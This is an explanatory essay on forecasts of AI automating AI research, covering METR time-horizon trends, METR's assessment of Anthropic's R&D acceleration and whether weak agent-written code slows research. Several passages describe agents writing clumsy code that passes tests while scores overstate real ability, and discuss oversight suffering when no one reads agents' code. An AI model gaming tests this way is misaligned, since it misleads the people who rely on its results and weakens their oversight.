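Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the published measurement of Anthropic's progress is based on benchmark scores, through the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If scores have risen faster than usefulness, the measured acceleration could be too high, although METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Cotra's naive extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

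Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but says people should have made a large part of this change months ago. He also warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

### How have the forecasts done so far?

Cotra's January forecast underestimated how quickly benchmark results would improve. Her median task horizon for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March she had replaced it with a guess of more than 100 hours, which now looks too high given METR's reported November estimate of about a working week.

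Horizons grew more slowly in 2025 than some people had expected. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as developers ran out of cheap ways to expand reinforcement learning. METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no slowdown yet.

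Lifland and Jurkovic's assumptions have held up well on METR's tasks. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the 80% horizon would reach 5.4 hours by November 2026 if every doubling took the same time, and about 12 hours if each doubling took less time than the last. METR's November estimate implies 7 to 10 hours, which is between the two.

The forecasters expected AI to affect real work more than it did, at least at first. Lifland wrote in April 2025 that benchmark progress had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work was smaller than he would have expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. Uplift was far behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters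 had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

A forecaster can therefore underestimate how quickly benchmark results will improve while overestimating how quickly real work will be automated. Forecasters can also underestimate progress in real work. *METR Time Horizons* gives a guess that AI companies would need models with horizons of about six months to double the speed of their research. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's research speed doubled with horizons of about a week, some 25 times shorter. The benchmark may have overstated what agents could do alone, while forecasters overstated how much agents would have to do alone to speed up research.

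### How much weight should horizons carry?

Critics most often object that nobody knows what horizon to require. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that horizons have "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, since it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. METR grades agents on whether they succeed, not on whether they do better than people, so even a superhuman AI would have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling on longer tasks, as people's does.

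Cotra argues that the required horizon could be quite short because most software projects can be split into pieces that take a few weeks. Agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. But if 80 hours were enough, the requirement would be 250 times lower than Lifland's ten years, which would more than cancel any of the discounts in the table of hand calculations.

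Kwa objects to how much the forecast depends on the shape of the trend. In the AI Futures Model, changing the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's note argues that horizons are too poorly defined to estimate this parameter precisely, and that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range of dates far more.

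The choice of success rate can also bias forecasts. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was far above the earlier trend, while its 80% horizon was roughly on a straight line from o3 through GPT-5.2. One reader took this as a sign that noise had inflated the 50% estimate. Forecasts that require 80% success should use the 80% trend. If that trend is now slower, using a doubling time from 50% horizons makes their dates too early.

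Forecasters who use horizons accept many of these criticisms. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to the charge that they rely too much on extending straight lines by saying that a straight line is a great place to start a forecast. In April 2026 the forecasters still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about coding automation, and *METR Time Horizons* called it the best benchmark available but noted that it covers only coding, which AI companies focus on disproportionately.

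By August, the AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight, because the level an automated coder requires is clearer and uplift's growth seems closer to exponential. It still used horizons because they are easier to measure than uplift and reflect AI's coding ability more directly than revenue does.

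## Does weak code quality slow the automation of AI research?

Weak code quality probably slows AI research less than it slows a public software project, because much research code runs once and nobody has to maintain it. Undetected mistakes in code that many experiments share are a greater risk to a laboratory. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If that is right, flaws in agents' code haven't prevented a large acceleration, but they may have made it smaller.

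### Code that runs once

Maintainers of a public library expect strangers to read and extend a change for years, while a researcher often needs code only to get a number. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to keep a certain layer in a language model. She asks an agent for an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the effect. The agent copies the whole 600-line training script, deletes the layer in the copy and trains five small models with each version. The average loss (a measure of prediction error) is 3.02 with the layer and 3.05 without it, so she keeps the layer. A maintainer would reject the duplicated script, but here it did no harm because she deleted the copy the same day.

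An incorrect script would have misled her. If the agent had also changed the learning rate in the copy, that alone could explain the difference of 0.03, and the script would still have run and produced a plausible number. She could check for this with little effort by putting the layer back into the copy and seeing whether the loss returns to 3.02. METR's maintainers rejected patches both for clumsy code and for code that didn't work, and a researcher can ignore only the first of these problems.

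Agents do especially well when a program can measure the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats for every new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original checks for correct results. Readability doesn't affect the score. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

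Agents may also make it easy to clean up code later. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A lab that can clean up code this quickly has less reason to insist on tidy code from the start. However, the agents in *SlopCodeBench* passed fewer tests as they built on their own earlier code.

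A laboratory can also choose its own standards. Anthropic's standard is whether its own engineers can understand the code and build on it. Many of its staff believe that, by this standard, Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. Some staff disagree, and these are impressions rather than blind ratings.

### Mistakes in shared systems

Training and inference systems are more like public projects, because they are large, last for years and serve many people. Suppose an agent changes a laboratory's data loader, the software that feeds text to training runs, so that a run can resume after a crash. The change passes its tests, but after a restart the loader goes back to the beginning of the data, and the model sees some text twice. This causes no error message, and two hundred experiments use the loader before someone notices. The team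 then has to find the runs that restarted, repeat them and reconsider any decisions based on them. If the agent duplicated the restart code instead of reusing the existing function, someone may fix one copy and miss the other.

Whether a review is worth the time depends on how many experiments use the code. It pays if:

p · c · N · L > R

Here p is the chance of a silent mistake, c is the chance that a reviewer catches it, N is the number of experiments the mistake would spoil, L is the work lost per experiment, and R is the time the review takes. Suppose a review takes two hours and catches half of all mistakes, and a spoiled experiment wastes eight hours. Reviewing a script for one experiment saves time on average only if the chance of a mistake is above 50%. For a loader that affects 200 experiments, the threshold is 0.25%. A laboratory could sensibly skip the first review and require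 the second, so a single quality discount for all AI research would be misleading.

Mistakes in one-off scripts can still lead a research team to build on bad ideas. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas, of which 10 really help. If its experiments have no bugs, the team approves 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, so 64% of the approved ideas are good. If a tenth of the experiments have a bug that makes the result a coin toss, only 47% are good.

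Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Agents can therefore repair shared systems quickly as well as damage them. But a crash is easy to notice, unlike a bug that makes a data loader repeat some of its data.

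Reviewing also takes researchers' time. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

If nobody reads the code, people will also find it harder to oversee later models. Someone who can't follow the training code can't easily check that it trains a model as intended. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people don't have to be involved in every task, as long as they can step in at enough points and work to understand the process. An employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

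### What Anthropic's figures measure

Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic's staff contributed in September 2026, according to Infobae's account of the company's securities filing. The share was over 80% in May. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Neither number measures the quality of the work.

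Claude's share of code goes up if it writes more lines than necessary. If people write 100 lines and Claude writes 900 where 300 would have been enough, its share is 90% instead of 75%. In an exchange on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader objected that the quality of merged code would then need to have fallen a great deal. Merged code does have to pass some kind of check, but Claude's share doesn't show how strict that check was.

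The 26% figure measures delegation, regardless of how useful the results were. Narayanan warns that delegating a task isn't the same as automating it, and that neither guarantees faster progress.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code sessions come closer to measuring quality. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A session counts as a success if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The judge doesn't assess whether another engineer could build on the code. Anthropic also groups the tasks by difficulty rather than by how long they take a person, so the success rates can't be converted into a task horizon.

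### How much research does poor code cost?

Kwa (2026) offers a way to estimate the cost, in a note with which some of his METR colleagues disagree. He started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and their other work hasn't sped up, the simplest version of his model gives:

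researcher uplift = (increase in code)^β

With β at one half, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive. This assumes the new lines are as useful as the old ones. In METR's first productivity trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines (interval 1.22 to 2.57) when they could use AI. Dividing eight by 1.83 to adjust for this leaves 4.4 times as much code, which makes a researcher about 2.1 times as productive. Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5 times.

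If only a share s of the code is useful, this model multiplies the uplift by the square root of s. When half of the code is useless, researchers are therefore 29% less productive than if all of it were useful. The pace of research falls by less, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion by Greenblatt that the pace rises with researchers' labour to the power of 0.55, which implies that it would fall by only 17%.

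This calculation treats bad code as useless, but as the data loader shows, a silent mistake also wastes computing power and can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. The model also becomes less reliable as the volume of code grows. According to the securities filing, the code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, which the formula would turn into an uplift of 6.7. Kwa says METR's staff already generate plenty of barely useful code that they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching agents at work. He adds that researchers who code much faster may have no time to read the code, which could make it even longer.

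### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that they did not request or receive hands-on access to the unreleased models.

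METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Naam also used.

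| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

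METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, notes that they also cover the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence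 had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Its private report had a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, Brinsa writes, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The size of the acceleration surprised some close observers. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

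### What would a doubling imply?

Cotra argues that if the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers far more than twofold. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and growth in training compute hasn't accelerated, so algorithms must account for the whole change. In METR's January forecasting model, for example, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At double the pace, it would grow 169-fold, and software would have to contribute 65-fold instead of 5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software progress would be 2.6 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

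Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

pace of software progress = √(labour × compute for experiments)

Making progress two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

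*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the process into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research leads to better models. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he did before, because two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have added a great deal of labour. Code quality matters most at this step, since higher scores would have added little labour if researchers had to redo most of what agents wrote. His view is therefore evidence against a very large loss from poor code, but he infers the extra labour from the pace of progress, and nobody has measured it directly. He remains unsure about the second step, because a shortage of computing power could still limit the acceleration later.

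In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks more computing power for experiments probably drove part of the acceleration. METR ruled out only training compute as a cause. In Cotra's formula, software progress at 2.6 times the old pace needs 6.8 times as much labour if compute for experiments keeps growing as before. If there is twice as much of that compute as the old trend would give, the labour needed drops to 3.4 times. The agents would then have contributed much less than Cotra thinks, and the flaws in their code could have slowed research more. Tadepalli also points out that automating AI research might not lead to superintelligence, which may need data from other fields.

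Narayanan expects AI research to follow the path of software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. These companies release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users have gained, and problems with code quality and maintenance are still emerging. He argues that researchers can see at once that they are producing more, but can often judge only in retrospect whether it was real progress.

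### Does the acceleration make the review gap irrelevant?

Test-only scoring may have inflated the benchmark results behind METR's estimate. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. But a constant bias can't create an acceleration. If real ability always improves 70% as fast as the scores, the scores overstate the pace by about 43% both before and after October 2025, so the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one is still 1.9.

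The bias could explain some of the acceleration only if it grew in late 2025. If real ability kept up with the scores until October 2025 and then improved 75% as fast, the true acceleration would be about 1.4 instead of 1.9. For there to be no acceleration, real ability would have to have improved only 53% as fast as the scores. The results on *Senior SWE-Bench* suggest that the bias shrank for code, since newer models' passing solutions met the quality standard more often. Ability at work that depends on judgment could still have fallen behind the scores.

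Pretraining loss could help check this because measuring it requires no graded tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's pretraining loss curve. The loss measures how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning, so a model can't lower it by writing clumsy code that passes tests. But it doesn't reflect the later training in which models learn to write code, so it can confirm only part of the progress.

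Even if AI did double the pace of progress, better code might have raised it further. Anthropic's engineers were still directing and reviewing agents' work, so the measured acceleration already reflects any time they spent on repairs. Suppose researchers are ten times as productive as before but spend a third of their time checking and fixing agents' code. If they didn't have to do that, they would be 15 times as productive, and by Cotra's formula software progress would be 22% faster. As agents speed up everything else, researchers could do more research in that third of their time, so they lose more by spending it on repairs.

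Some of the slowdown from weak code may also come later. METR's data cover about one year of faster progress, but hard-to-read code in a training system can cause problems for as long as the system is in use. If agents become good enough at cleaning up code, they may prevent these problems. Otherwise, part of the recent speed will have come from putting off maintenance.
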